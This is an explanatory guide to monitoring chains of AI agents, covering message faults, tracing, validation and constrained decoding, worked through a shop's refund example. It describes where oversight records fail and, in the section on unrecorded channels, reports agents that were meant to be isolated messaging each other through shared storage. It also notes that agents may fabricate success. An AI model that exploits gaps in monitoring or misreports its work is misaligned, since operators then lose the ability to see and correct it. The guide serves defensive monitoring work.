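# Monitoring chains of AI agents for abnormal messages, format drift and unexpected behaviour

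## How a chain of AI agents handles a request, and what can go wrong between them

Monitoring a chain of AI agents means recording and checking the messages that the agents and the ordinary software around them exchange while handling a request. An agent here is a large language model (the kind of program behind a chatbot, which reads and writes text) that acts on a task by calling tools or sending messages to other agents. In many services now, a chatbot takes the request, and several other agents plan the work and look things up. The chain ends at structured systems, which are databases, payment services and other conventional software that accepts only input in a fixed form. The whole arrangement is an agent chain, and each message passed from a sender to a receiver is a hop.

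Engineers have monitored chains of conventional software for decades. Messages between those programs also get lost, delayed and damaged, but they have a fixed structure, so the receiver can usually tell. AI agents often write to each other in open-ended prose. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a message can lose or change part of its content and still be fully readable, and that the next agent carries on with what it received.

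### Tool calls, schemas and two protocols

A language model can only write text, so every action it takes starts as text. The developer gives the model a list of tools, with each tool's name, description and required arguments. In a tool call, the model writes the name of a tool and its arguments in an agreed format. The program around the model reads this, runs the tool, and adds the result to the model's next input.

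The agreed format is nearly always JSON, a plain-text notation that puts named fields and their values between braces, as in `{"order_id": "A1027"}`. A schema is a machine-readable statement of the fields, types and limits that a message must satisfy. Checking a message against a schema takes little computation and gives the same result every time, but it detects only violations of the rules someone wrote into the schema.

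Two open protocols are in common use for these exchanges. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) covers messages between an agent and a tool. According to its specification page, *Tools* (2026), a server publishes an input schema for each tool and can also publish an output schema. If there is an output schema, the server must follow it, and the receiving side "should" check that it did but is not required to. MCP also keeps no session between calls. A server that has to keep track of a shopping basket or a transaction returns an identifier as an ordinary string, and the model has to copy that string correctly into every later call.

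The fifth and current version of MCP dates from 28 July 2026. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that MCP's developer kits are downloaded more than 400 million times a month, four times the figure at the start of the year. The next version should follow on 30 March 2027, according to Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026).

The Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol handles communication between agents. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reduces it to four objects: an agent card that describes what an agent can do and how to reach it, a task with an identifier and a state, messages, and the artifacts the task produces. A message may contain structured data or free text. The protocol treats the remote agent as opaque, so the sender sees the card, the task and its states, but not the other agent's tools, memory or plan. A task can end as completed,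 failed, cancelled or rejected. "Completed" means only that the remote agent finished, so the result may still be wrong.

Google published A2A in April 2025, and the first stable version followed in March 2026. In August the protocol moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts MCP. The foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations back the protocol and that it is used in production in finance, supply chains and mobile phones.

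### A refund request, hop by hop

Suppose a customer of an online shop writes that the lamp from order A1027 arrived broken and asks for a refund. A front-end chatbot receives the message. The agents behind it are a planner, an order agent with access to the order database, and a refund agent with access to the refund service. If everything goes well, the chain produces these messages:

| Hop | From → to | Message |
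|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbot → planner | Customer reports that the lamp from order A1027 arrived broken and wants a refund. |
| 2 | Planner → order agent | Lamp from order A1027 reported broken on arrival. Look up the order and send the refund agent what it needs to decide. |
| 3 | Order agent → database | `{"order_id": "A1027"}` |
| 4 | Database → order agent | `{"order_id": "A1027", "item": "desk lamp", "price": 39.00, "currency": "EUR", "delivered": "2026-11-24"}` |
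| 5 | Order agent → refund agent | `{"order_id": "A1027", "amount": 39.00, "currency": "EUR", "evidence": {"item": "desk lamp", "delivered": "2026-11-24", "report": "arrived broken"}}` |
| 6 | Refund agent → refund service | `{"order_id": "A1027", "amount": 39.00, "currency": "EUR", "reason": "damaged on arrival"}` |
| 7 | Refund service → refund agent | `{"status": "accepted", "refund_id": "R-5531"}` |
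| 8 | Refund agent → chatbot | Refund of 39.00 EUR for order A1027 accepted, reference R-5531. |

Hops 3, 4, 6 and 7 connect an agent to a structured system, so the shop might run them over MCP. The other four connect agents, and A2A would suit them. The refund service is the strictest member of the chain. It accepts an object with four fields and nothing else:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
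    "order_id": {"type": "string"},
    "amount":   {"type": "number"},
    "currency": {"type": "string"},
    "reason":   {"type": "string"}
  },
  "required": ["order_id", "amount", "currency", "reason"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

### Four faults in the same request

**JSON in a Markdown fence.** Chatbots format code for human readers in Markdown, which marks the start and end of a code block with three backticks. At hop 6 the refund agent formats its JSON the same way. It writes a line with three backticks and the word "json", then the correct object, then three more backticks. A person glancing at the message would see nothing wrong, but the refund service's parser stops at the first character because no JSON value begins with a backtick.

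**A valid message without its evidence.** At hop 5 the order agent sends only `{"order_id": "A1027", "amount": 39.00, "currency": "EUR"}`. The JSON is valid and every value is correct, but the refund agent has no grounds for judging the claim. It still has nearly everything the refund service requires, and it can fill in "customer request" as the reason, so the payment goes through. The fault is hard to notice because this customer deserved the refund, but the same gap would also let through a claim that the shop should have refused. In a closely similar case from Zhou and colleagues' experiments, a checking agent accepted a readable message that lacked three required evidence fields, and the run counted as a failure even though the text of the answer was correct.

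The order agent sends **an off-topic reply** at hop 5, a paragraph on choosing the right bulb for a desk lamp. The paragraph is fluent and even about lamps, but it doesn't answer the request. The refund agent may ask again, stall, or put together a refund from whatever information it can find. If the shop had set a schema for hop 5, a check would have rejected the bare paragraph but accepted the same paragraph inside the `report` field.

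**A wrong order number that every agent accepts.** At hop 2 the planner swaps two digits and writes A1072, which is another customer's order for a floor lamp costing 89.00 EUR. The database returns the correct record for A1072, and the order agent forwards it with full evidence. The refund agent sees a recently delivered lamp and a report of damage, and the service pays 89.00 EUR to the other customer. The chatbot then tells the first customer that the refund is on its way. From hop 3 onwards every message is well formed, complete, on topic and consistent with the one before it, so only a comparison with hop 1 would expose the mistake.

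Of these four, only the fence raises an error by itself. The wrong order number would also have raised one if A1072 had happened not to exist.

Errors may not appear where an operator looks for them. MCP has two channels for errors. A request that is malformed or names an unknown tool comes back as a protocol error; text that is not JSON gets the code −32700. A request in proper form with a bad value, such as a date in the wrong format, comes back as a tool error. The documentation of the project's TypeScript kit, Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, describes this as a successful result with the flag `isError: true`, intended to let the model read the explanation and try again with better arguments. This helps the agent, but a dashboard that counts failed requests will miss these errors because they count as successes. With that kit, protocol errors go to the surrounding program and do not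 reach the model.

The refund chain is invented, but measured systems show a similar imbalance. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced ten kinds of fault into five applications whose agents talk over A2A and call tools over MCP, and listed the sign that each fault leaves in the records. Two of the ten, a failing tool and a timed-out delegation, leave an explicit error. Delays show up as long durations, and loops as repeated identical calls. An observer can recognise corrupted tool output only by comparing it with a fault-free run of the same input, and can recognise a misdirected call only by knowing which tool or agent the sender meant to call. A live shop has no fault-free run for comparison, because each customer's request comes in once.

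### Seven classes of fault that a receiver can see

Zhou and colleagues offer the most useful way to sort faults at a single hop. They collected fault descriptions from 31 communication standards and earlier studies, and grouped what a receiver observes into seven classes. They kept these separate from the original cause (such as a dropped network packet) and the later damage. The last column below is an inference from how the refund chain works.

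| Class | What the receiver sees | Instance in the refund request | Error by itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeliness | A message arrives late or misses its deadline | The database record takes 40 seconds to reach the order agent | Only if someone set a deadline |
| Availability | A required message never arrives | The hand-over at hop 5 gets lost | Only if some program is waiting for it with a time limit |
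| Semantic integrity | A readable message has a changed or misattached meaning | A1072 stands in place of A1027 | No |
| Parseability and completeness | The receiver cannot parse the message, or required content is missing | The Markdown fence at hop 6; the missing evidence at hop 5 | The fence does, the missing evidence does not |
| Repetition | The same request or delivery comes again | After a retry the refund service receives hop 6 twice and pays twice | Only if the service refuses duplicates |
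| Ordering and freshness | The receiver gets out-of-order or outdated information | The order agent works from a stored record that predates a partial refund | No |
| Contract validity | Field names, types or relations break the agreed form | `orderId` stands in place of `order_id` | Yes, if the receiver checks the schema |

The table has no row for the off-topic reply. Zhou and colleagues study faults on the path between agents and exclude errors that come purely from a model's own reasoning. Strictly, the swapped digits belong in the table only if a relay garbled them, not if the planner miscopied them. But the order agent receives the same message either way, so a monitor that watches the hop can use the seven classes without identifying where the fault came from.

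### Three groups of agent failure

Many researchers use MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, to classify what the agents themselves do wrong. *LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2026) credits the taxonomy to Cemri and colleagues, lists its three groups, and uses it to describe what its own monitor covers.

*Specification issues* are breaches of an agent's task or role: the agent disobeys its instructions, takes on another agent's job, repeats steps, or loses track of the earlier conversation. For example, a refund agent is told to return the price paid but requests 50 EUR for a 39 EUR lamp.

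*Inter-agent misalignment* covers problems between agents, such as drifting off the goal, withholding information or ignoring what another agent sent. The paragraph about light bulbs is an example of drifting off the goal. An order agent that sees an earlier refund on the record and doesn't mention it would be withholding information.

*Verification or termination deficiencies* are failures to check the work or to stop at the right point. The wrong order number belongs in this category as well as in the table above. The planner made the mistake, but the shop paid out the money because no later agent compared the name on the order with the customer's name.

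So one bad run can carry a label from each scheme. The seven classes apply to a single message and suit automatic checks, while MAST applies to a whole run, which a person or model has to read before labelling it.

MAST also fits chains that cross company borders less well, because its categories come from systems whose agents share a workspace and a coordinating program. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) compares MAST with failures among agents that keep their own private state. It finds that three MAST modes (lost conversation history, conversation reset and step repetition) presuppose a shared process and have no counterpart among such agents. Some failures in the newer list also have no close match in MAST, such as when one agent has a capability that the others never discover. Both points would apply if the shop's refund agent belonged to an outside payment company.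 Requests could still be repeated, however, because a network retry can duplicate a request across any border.

### Anomaly, failure and silent failure

An anomaly is a message or run that departs from a stated rule or from past normal behaviour. A failure is a run that misses its goal. Monitors detect anomalies as a way to find the failures operators care about. This relies on an assumption, stated by Solomon and colleagues, that failures show up as abnormal behaviour in how agents execute and communicate. The assumption holds often enough to be useful, but some failures produce no anomaly, and some anomalies occur in runs that meet their goal.

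Many anomalies do no harm. If the order agent's first database query times out but the second returns the record, the run takes longer than usual and contains an error, but the customer still gets the right refund. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) suggests how common this can be. In the study, groups of agents debated questions over several rounds, and a language model then marked errors in the transcripts without being told how each debate ended. Of 500 debates that reached the correct answer, 91.2% still contained at least one error. Reasoning mistakes were equally common in successful and failed debates, at 35%, but failures to recover from or correct errors appeared in 37% of the successful debates and 94% of the failed ones.

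The 91.2% figure probably doesn't apply to a refund chain, where most agents write once and have no second round to revise their answers. But it is still a good reason not to treat every recorded mistake as an incident.

A run can also fail without looking odd. A silent failure is a run that misses its goal without raising an error. The payment for order A1072 failed this way, with the usual eight hops, the usual length and valid JSON throughout. Zhou and colleagues define the term somewhat more narrowly, as a run in which an injected fault passes without immediate rejection and the task later fails. By that definition, about a fifth of their recorded failures were silent.

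### How to score a monitor

A monitor is any rule, statistical model or language model that reads runs or messages and raises alerts. Suppose a monitor watches 1,000 refund requests, 50 of which went wrong.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad runs | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Good runs | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of bad runs that the monitor flags (40 of 50, or 80%). The false-alarm rate is the share of good runs that it flags (95 of 950, or 10%). Precision is the share of flagged runs that are bad (40 of 135, or about 30%). Accuracy is the share of all runs that the monitor judges correctly (89.5%). Accuracy is nearly useless here because a monitor that never raised an alert would score 95%.

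Most monitors produce a score rather than a yes or no, and the operator picks the threshold above which a score triggers an alert. A lower threshold catches more bad runs but also flags more good ones. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the scores separate bad runs from good ones without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random bad run scores higher than a random good one, with ties counting as half. If two bad runs score 0.9 and 0.4 and three good runs score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, there are six bad-good pairs. The bad run scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

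Recall, the false-alarm rate and AUROC do not depend on how common bad runs are, but precision depends on it heavily. If only 10 of the 1,000 requests go wrong instead of 50, the same monitor, with its 80% recall and 10% false-alarm rate, catches 8 bad runs and flags 99 good ones, so precision falls from 30% to about 7%. Test sets often contain a far higher proportion of failures than a working service does, so a monitor with a respectable AUROC on a benchmark can still overwhelm a real shop's staff with false alarms.

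## Recording messages so that one request can be followed across all agents

A monitor can detect that the planner wrote A1072 where the customer had written A1027 only if it has both messages and a record that they belong to the same request. Collecting the messages is easy enough, since most agent programs can write logs. Matching them is harder because a busy shop handles many refunds at once, its agents may run on different machines, and the lookup of A1072 looks like any other in the order agent's own log.

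### Traces, spans and a shared identifier

Distributed tracing solves the matching problem for conventional software, and it works for agents too. A trace is the linked record of everything done for one request. It consists of spans, each covering one operation, such as a model call or a database query. A span has a name, a start and end time, and attributes, which are named values such as the agent's name.

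The spans stay linked because each program passes the trace's identifier along with its message, which is called context propagation. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that does this at every hand-over between agents. The tool adds the context to each outgoing message and restores it on receipt. It builds on OpenTelemetry, an open standard with software kits for producing and collecting traces.

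In the refund chain, the process runs as follows:

1. The customer's message reaches the chatbot. No trace exists yet, so the chatbot's tracing library draws a random trace identifier and opens the first span, the root.
2. The chatbot sends hop 1 as a web request. The library adds a header in the format of W3C Trace Context, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium.
3. The planner's library reads the header and opens a span with the same trace identifier, recording the chatbot's span as its parent.
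4. When the planner writes to the order agent, its library sends the same trace identifier with the planner's own span as the new parent. The later agents do likewise.
5. Each program sends its finished spans to a central store. They arrive in no particular order, but the store can group them by trace identifier and arrange them by parent.

The header at hop 1 might look like this:

```
traceparent: 00-7c1f0a52e94b4d3f8a6e21b7d05c9e14-b3e8417a0c6d92f5-01
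```

The four parts are the version of the format, the trace identifier, the identifier of the sending span, and a set of flags. Here the flags are 01, which means that the sender is recording this trace. The software around the agents handles all of this, so the language models never have to copy the trace identifier, unlike the basket and transaction identifiers that MCP servers return.

Once the store has joined the spans, the refund request looks like this (times in seconds from the customer's message):

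```
handle_request (chatbot)                            0.0 – 8.9
├─ chat: writes hop 1                               0.1 – 0.9
├─ invoke_agent planner                             0.9 – 2.2
│  ├─ chat: writes hop 2                            1.0 – 2.1
│  └─ invoke_agent order_agent                      2.2 – 5.0
│     ├─ chat: chooses the lookup                   2.3 – 3.0
│     ├─ execute_tool get_order (hops 3, 4)         3.0 – 3.2
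│     ├─ chat: writes hop 5                         3.3 – 4.9
│     └─ invoke_agent refund_agent                  5.0 – 8.2
│        ├─ chat: writes hop 6                      5.1 – 6.2
│        ├─ execute_tool create_refund (hops 6, 7)  6.2 – 6.9
│        └─ chat: writes hop 8                      7.0 – 8.1
└─ chat: answers the customer                       8.2 – 8.9
```

A child span can outlast its parent because the planner doesn't wait for the order agent to finish. The tree makes it easy to see, for example, that seven model calls took up most of the nine seconds and the database took a fifth of a second.

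The run with the wrong order number would produce a tree of the same shape, but hops 1 and 2 are now next to each other in one record, so even a simple program can compare their order numbers. Statistical detectors and language models that look for failures can start from the same tree.

### What to store for each message

The tree shows who did what and when, but a monitor needs more information to judge the messages themselves. The list below combines fields from several tracing tools with those needed to detect the faults in the refund chain.

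| Field | Value at hop 5 | What a monitor can detect with it |
|---|---|---|
| Message identifier | `msg-5` | A message that never arrived, or arrived twice |
| Trace and parent span | `7c1f…`, order agent's span | A contradiction between this message and an earlier one |
| Sender and receiver | Order agent, refund agent | A misdirected message, or two agents that don't normally talk |
| Task | `refund-A1027` | A message that doesn't serve the task, or a task left unfinished |
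| Session | `conv-301` | Another customer's data in this conversation; a second claim for the same lamp a day later |
| Round | 1 | Loops and repeated steps |
| Payload | The JSON object with its evidence | Missing evidence, off-topic text, a changed number |
| Schema and its version | `refund-evidence`, 3 | A breach of the form in force at the time |
| Version of agent, prompt and model | `2.4.1` | A change in behaviour that began with an update |
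| Time sent and time received | 14:02:07.1, 14:02:07.3 | Delays, wrong order, outdated information |

Recording each message at both ends helps show where an error arose. Seyedghorban and colleagues use a send span and a receive span, each holding the message identifier, the two agents, the channel, a short preview and a hash. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the full text, and it changes if the text changes. The hashes at the two ends will differ if a relay garbled the order number between the planner and the order agent, but match if the planner miscopied the number before sending it.

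The version fields are the easiest to forget. An operator who records only the model requested may miss a change by the provider, because a general model name can refer to different dated versions over time. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* therefore has separate attributes for the model requested and the model that generated the response.

### The OpenTelemetry conventions in late 2026

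An operator can search for all calls by the refund agent only if every program records the agent's name under the same attribute. OpenTelemetry's semantic conventions list such agreed names. For agents, they define operations such as `invoke_agent` and `execute_tool`, which appear in the tree above. They also define attributes for the agent's name, identifier and version, the conversation, the number of tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) and the type of any error. Another attribute records the kind of output the caller requested. If its value is `json` and the reply begins with a Markdown fence, a monitor can flag the mismatch without any rules specific to refunds.

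These names are not final. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, lists an operation for whole workflows and a split between remote and local agent calls among the additions in version 1.41. In June the project moved the conventions for generative AI and MCP to their own repository. On 21 August, that repository still had the status "Development" and no official release (Wang, 2026, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*).

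Because the conventions are unfinished, two agents in the same chain can use different names for the same operation. Under the transition rules, a library that used version 1.36 or earlier should keep producing the old names until the operator sets an option for the new ones. A search for the new name will then miss the agent that still uses the old one. *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild* (Groves, 2026) lists tools that claim to follow the conventions but use their own names or the wrong data types, so it is worth checking the spans a tool actually produces. Supporting a new agent framework is also still largely manual. In November OpenTelemetry (2026) described the work as finding places to hook in, mapping the framework's operations to the conventions, testing the result and maintaining it as the framework changes.

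An operator starting now should probably adopt OpenTelemetry's conventions, pin all agents to the same version and test that they use it. The alternative is a private vocabulary that no other tool can interpret. The conventions also include a standard event for attaching an evaluator's score and explanation to the operation being evaluated. OpenTelemetry doesn't compute the score, but the event lets operators keep a monitor's verdict in the same record as the message.

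### Full text, preview or hash

The conventions leave the content of messages, including prompts, replies and tool results, out of the record unless the operator opts in. This default protects customers, but it also hides most of the faults in the refund chain.

Only a record of the full text would expose all four faults from the refund example. A hash alone exposes alteration in transit and exact repeats, so it would miss all four if each message arrived as the agent wrote it. A preview of the first 40 characters would show two of them, the fence that opens the message at hop 6 and the paragraph about light bulbs at hop 5. It would miss the other two because it ends before the point where the evidence should appear and, at hop 1, breaks off in the middle of the word "order", just before the number that a monitor would have to compare.

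The shop can catch the wrong order number with less work by extracting a few critical values, such as the order number and the amount, and storing them as separate attributes. A monitor can then compare these values across hops without access to the conversation, but this works only for values that someone thought to extract.

Recording the full text of messages takes up more space than one might expect. Each model call usually includes the conversation so far, so the same sentences are recorded repeatedly. *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026), a recording system, limits this by storing content under its hash and putting only a reference in the event record.

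The larger problem is that recordings can contain sensitive data. A refund request can include a name, an address and a private complaint. Wong and Chen warn that full recordings may also hold passwords and source code, even when they stay on the operator's own machine. Hashing doesn't make such data anonymous. If all the shop's order numbers are the letter A followed by four digits, there are only 10,000 possible messages at hop 3, and anyone with a laptop can hash them all and find the match. A hash with a secret key avoids this.

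Wang advises operators to decide, before they turn on content recording, which systems may record full text, what they must filter out, where the data may go, how long it stays and who may read it. The shop could reasonably keep the metadata of every message for months, and the full text for a few days in a separate store with tighter access. That gives monitors time to read the text, but if a customer complains after three weeks, only the metadata will be left.

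### Which traces to keep

Operators may also want to keep only a sample of traces to reduce storage costs. In *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability*, Siddharth, Garai and colleagues (2026) say that unneeded traces increase storage bills. Their system at IBM includes an agent that recommends which traces to prune, but it must ask the user before applying a sampling policy.

The simplest method is to choose at the start which requests to keep. The chatbot selects, say, one in ten and passes the decision along in the flags of the `traceparent` header, so that all agents keep or drop the same requests. If each agent chose separately, the shop would end up with fragments of many traces and few whole ones. But the choice is made before anyone can tell which requests will go wrong, so a 10% sample would keep only about five of the 50 bad runs in the earlier example of 1,000 requests.

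It is better to decide which traces to keep after the request ends. The store holds all spans until then and keeps every trace with an error or an unusual duration, plus a random share of the rest. This always keeps the trace with the Markdown fence, but the payment to the wrong customer has no error and a normal duration, so its trace is kept only by chance. If the random share is 10%, there is a 90% chance that the trace is gone by the time the first customer asks where the money is. Silent failures like this are a reason to sample only the bulky text and keep the basic fields for every request.

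### Recording inside the agent or outside it

The most detailed records come from code running inside the agent's program. *AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) wraps each public method of the program. The wrapper records the start, runs the original method, and records the result or error. It also captures the model's prompts and replies, including any written reasoning the provider exposes. Developers don't have to change the agent's own code, and if the connection to the central store fails, the records go to a local file. AlSayyad and colleagues describe the overhead as low but report no measurement of it.

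A gateway is a program outside the agents that their calls to models or MCP servers pass through, so it can record the calls of every agent in one place. Wang, whose company sells a gateway, notes that it cannot record planning and tools that run inside an agent's own program, or calls that bypass it.

Both methods leave a gap, because a recorder inside the agent captures only what the agent's software reports. A reported command may not have run, and a tool may start other programs that don't appear in the trace. To close this gap, Wong and Chen's system also watches the operating system for new processes, changed files and network connections. It links a command to a process only if exactly one observed process fits. The link can still be wrong if the true process wasn't observed.

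The portable version of the recorder increased median run time by between 62.3% and 408.8% in three Linux test workloads that read and wrote files and started other processes. An agent that spends most of its time waiting for a model might slow down less, but Wong and Chen didn't test that. The portable version also takes snapshots at intervals, so it can miss a process that starts and ends between two of them. Other tools of this type are becoming easier to install. OpenTelemetry's recorder for running Linux programs, which needs no change to their source code, reached version 1.0.0 in October 2026.

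A refund chain hardly needs anything this elaborate, because the refund service already keeps its own list of payments, which no agent writes. If the shop compares that list with the `create_refund` spans each night, it will find payments with no matching trace and traces with no matching payment.

### Where the record breaks

Many chains don't produce the tree above, including IBM's system, even though its purpose is observability. Five of its agents record their model and tool calls with a kit built on OpenTelemetry, but each writes to its own log. To follow a request, an engineer has to join the logs of all the agents it reached. Siddharth and colleagues note that passing the trace context over A2A would let engineers follow the request directly. Until then, the obvious way to join the logs is by time, which Wong and Chen consider unsafe when several operations overlap. For example, an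 engineer could confuse the records of two refunds handled in the same second.

Context can also get lost between protocols or companies. The client and server in an MCP exchange can both record their work correctly and still produce two unrelated traces. The MCP conventions specify how to carry the W3C context across, but Wang points out that implementations may not do this. A local MCP server that communicates over standard input and output has no web headers, so the context has to travel inside the message. In the refund tree, lost context would appear as a `get_order` span with nothing beneath it and, elsewhere in the store, a database trace with no customer. An operator can count these orphaned traces and watch for a rise. A separate problem is that an outside payment company may accept the identifier but keep its own spans private.

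Even a complete tree may not show who authorised an action. Suppose the customer wants a refund for the lamp and only a price check on a chair, and the planner gives the refund agent both jobs. If the refund agent then refunds the chair, the tree shows that it called the refund service, but may not show which job it was doing. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) describes this gap and proposes sending more fields with the trace context: an identifier for each delegation, a link to the delegation above it, and the original intent. The paper proposes an architecture and reports no measurements, but the fields would be easy to add and seem worth having for any chain that spends money.

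The status code can also be misleading. All 13 spans in the run that paid the wrong customer end without an error, because every operation finished. Conventional platforms rely heavily on this kind of signal. Steinder and Franke (2026) observe in *Towards an Agent Operating System* that health checks in cloud software return a plain yes or no, on the assumption that programs report their state faithfully, whereas a capable agent under pressure may fabricate success. In the example, the status was misleading even though the order agent had fabricated nothing.

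An empty dashboard can mean that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting, according to a November post on OpenTelemetry's blog. Operators can tell which by sending a test request through the whole chain every few minutes.

### Channels that nobody recorded

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly through shared internal storage (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that responders had already traced a 27 June alert to such messages but decided that the evaluation could continue. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), two side effects led to a wider response. These were an outage on 4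 July, after earlier activity of the same kind, and an alert on 19 July about unusual identity-related calls. An operator therefore has to record every place that two agents can both write to and read from, including shared files, caches and databases, and make sure that the people who receive the alerts know what traffic there would mean.

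## Checking the form of each message

Once a trace holds all the messages of a request, checking their form takes less computation than any other way of using the trace. Ordinary code can do this in milliseconds, without a language model. It can run four such checks on the message at hop 6, which the refund agent sends to the refund service to trigger payment.

### Four checks on one refund message

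Each message must first parse as JSON. The parser returns an error if a Markdown fence surrounds the JSON, a sentence comes before the opening brace, or the message breaks off halfway. It does not detect errors within well-formed JSON.

The next check compares the object with the schema. The refund service's own schema requires three strings and a number, so it already rejects a renamed field, a missing currency and an amount in quotation marks. It would still accept an amount of −39 or an order number that reads "the lamp". The shop can tighten the four fields:

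```json
"order_id": {"type": "string", "pattern": "^A[0-9]{4}$"},
"amount":   {"type": "number", "exclusiveMinimum": 0, "maximum": 80000},
"currency": {"type": "string", "enum": ["EUR", "JPY"]},
"reason":   {"type": "string", "maxLength": 200}
```

The sender and receiver also need to use the same version of the schema. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), which describes a method for specifying agents through contracts, lists a mismatch between agent versions among the failures that tests should trigger.

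Each field in a message can be valid on its own even when the combination is wrong. Suppose the shop also sells in Japan, where the lamp costs 6,500 yen, and the refund agent writes 6,500 with the currency EUR. A conditional rule in the schema can catch this by requiring that the amount not exceed 500 when the currency is EUR. *MPAC* (2026), a protocol for agents that work for different people, uses such if/then rules to apply the right schema to each of its 21 message types. But standard JSON Schema can't compare two values in a message, such as a total and the sum of its items. That takes ordinary code, which many Python developers write as validators using the Pydantic library.

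*Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (Verma, 2026) reports that all 2,875 model outputs checked for agreement between their fields passed. Models may rarely contradict themselves within one short object, but another 1,122 outputs had already failed a simpler check, so their fields were never compared.

The last check compares the message with earlier ones. The wrong order number, A1072, passes the first three checks, but a program can catch it by extracting every string of the form A plus four digits from the customer's message and checking the number against them. Verma describes how to build such a check in Pydantic, by passing the earlier output to the validator, but did not implement it, so the study gives no rate for this fault.

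The comparison can also fail, because a customer may mention two orders or write only "my lamp arrived broken". It is safer to check in the database as well that the order belongs to the customer who is logged in.

| Check | What it needs | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing | The message | The fence, prose before the JSON, a message cut short | Any fault inside valid JSON |
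| Schema | The message and its schema | Missing or renamed fields, wrong types, over-long text | Wrong values of the right form |
| Agreement between fields | Conditional rules or code | 6,500 EUR for a 6,500-yen lamp | Values that are wrong but consistent |
| Agreement with earlier messages | The trace | A1072 in place of A1027 | The wrong one of two orders the customer named |

None of the four checks would detect an irrelevant paragraph about light bulbs in a free-text field, or evidence that is present but worthless. The order of the checks also matters, because a message that fails one usually doesn't reach the next, so the error report leaves out any problems the later checks would have found.

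### Constrained decoding

An operator can also prevent malformed messages while the model is writing. For each token it writes, a language model scores every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it picks one. In constrained decoding, that software first translates the schema into a grammar and keeps track of the current position in it. Before each pick, it removes ("masks") all tokens that would break the grammar. At the start of hop 6, the only visible character allowed is an opening brace, so the model can't begin with a backtick. After `"currency": "`, it can write only EUR or JPY.

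Constrained decoding works well for structure. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) tested five small models on 14 tasks. Without constraints, four of the five produced valid output on 11 to 13 tasks. With constraints, all five produced valid output on all 14. Of the two decoders tested, XGrammar took 4 to 8 milliseconds to prepare a schema and Outlines took up to 19.5 seconds.

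In the same test, two models had written prices as text instead of numbers. The constraint fixed that completely, but it did not ensure that models finished their tasks. When a task needed a web search and an email, the smallest model called only the search tool, with or without constraints, because the schema required just one call. Another model made both calls and got full marks, although the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

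*Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) gives similar examples from diffusion language models. Constrained decoding removed prose replies and capitalisation errors in argument names, but the model could still choose a wrong value that the schema allowed.

Enforcing a format during decoding may even make the content worse. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) had a model with 1.5 billion parameters turn 200 requests into calendar entries. Every output was valid both when the prompt merely described the JSON object and when the decoder enforced it, but enforcement reduced the share of outputs that were right from 91.5% to 48.0%. Nearly all the errors were in the length of the meeting, such as 180 minutes for a request that said 30, which a parser would not detect.

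Chavan found the opposite, with content improving under constraints in nearly every case. Lack of room to reason might explain some of Ray's other results, where models had to do arithmetic and answer in bare JSON. It doesn't explain the calendar errors well, because the request states the duration and the model only has to copy it. Both studies used models of at most 4 billion parameters, so neither shows how constraints affect the large hosted models a shop would probably use. Ray advises letting the model work freely and imposing the format afterwards. Some hosted models already work roughly this way. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Structured outputs*, the grammar applies to the final answer but not to the model's thinking.

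### Why validation is still necessary

The main providers offer constrained decoding as a standard feature. According to their documentation, it makes retries for format errors unnecessary, with exceptions that matter for the refund message.

Decoders support only part of JSON Schema. Anthropic's decoder doesn't accept limits on numbers or text length, so it would return an error for the tightened schema above. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* lists number limits and patterns as supported, but not limits on text length. Databricks' *Structured outputs* says that Databricks doesn't enforce length limits either. The shop would have to remove the 200-character limit from the schema it sends and check the text's length when the message arrives.

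Output can also break the schema during normal operation. A model that refuses a request for safety reasons may return a refusal message, and one that reaches its token limit may return an incomplete object. Anthropic's service returns refusals with a success status code, so the operator has to check the field that gives the reason for stopping. The service may also change the capitalisation of a value from a fixed list. If the refund service accepted only "Damaged on arrival", it might receive "Damaged On Arrival", with no error from the model's side.

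The decoder can accept output that violates the schema. *DConstrain* (2026) reports an audit of 305 schemas that its own decoder had rejected. For 124 of them, another decoder, XGrammar, accepted a complete JSON text that violated the original schema. The audit covered only rejected schemas, so 124 out of 305 isn't an error rate for everyday use, but it is a reason not to rely on the decoder as the only check.

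A grammar for one message also can't check that message against what the customer wrote five hops earlier. And an operator can't constrain a model run by an outside payment company.

### Validating and retrying

*Is Three the Magic Number?* (2026), a study of programming tools, describes the usual alternative as a cycle: generate, validate, repair, and stop when the output is valid or the attempts run out. For hop 6 it looks like this:

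1. The refund agent writes its message.
2. The program around the agent runs the checks.
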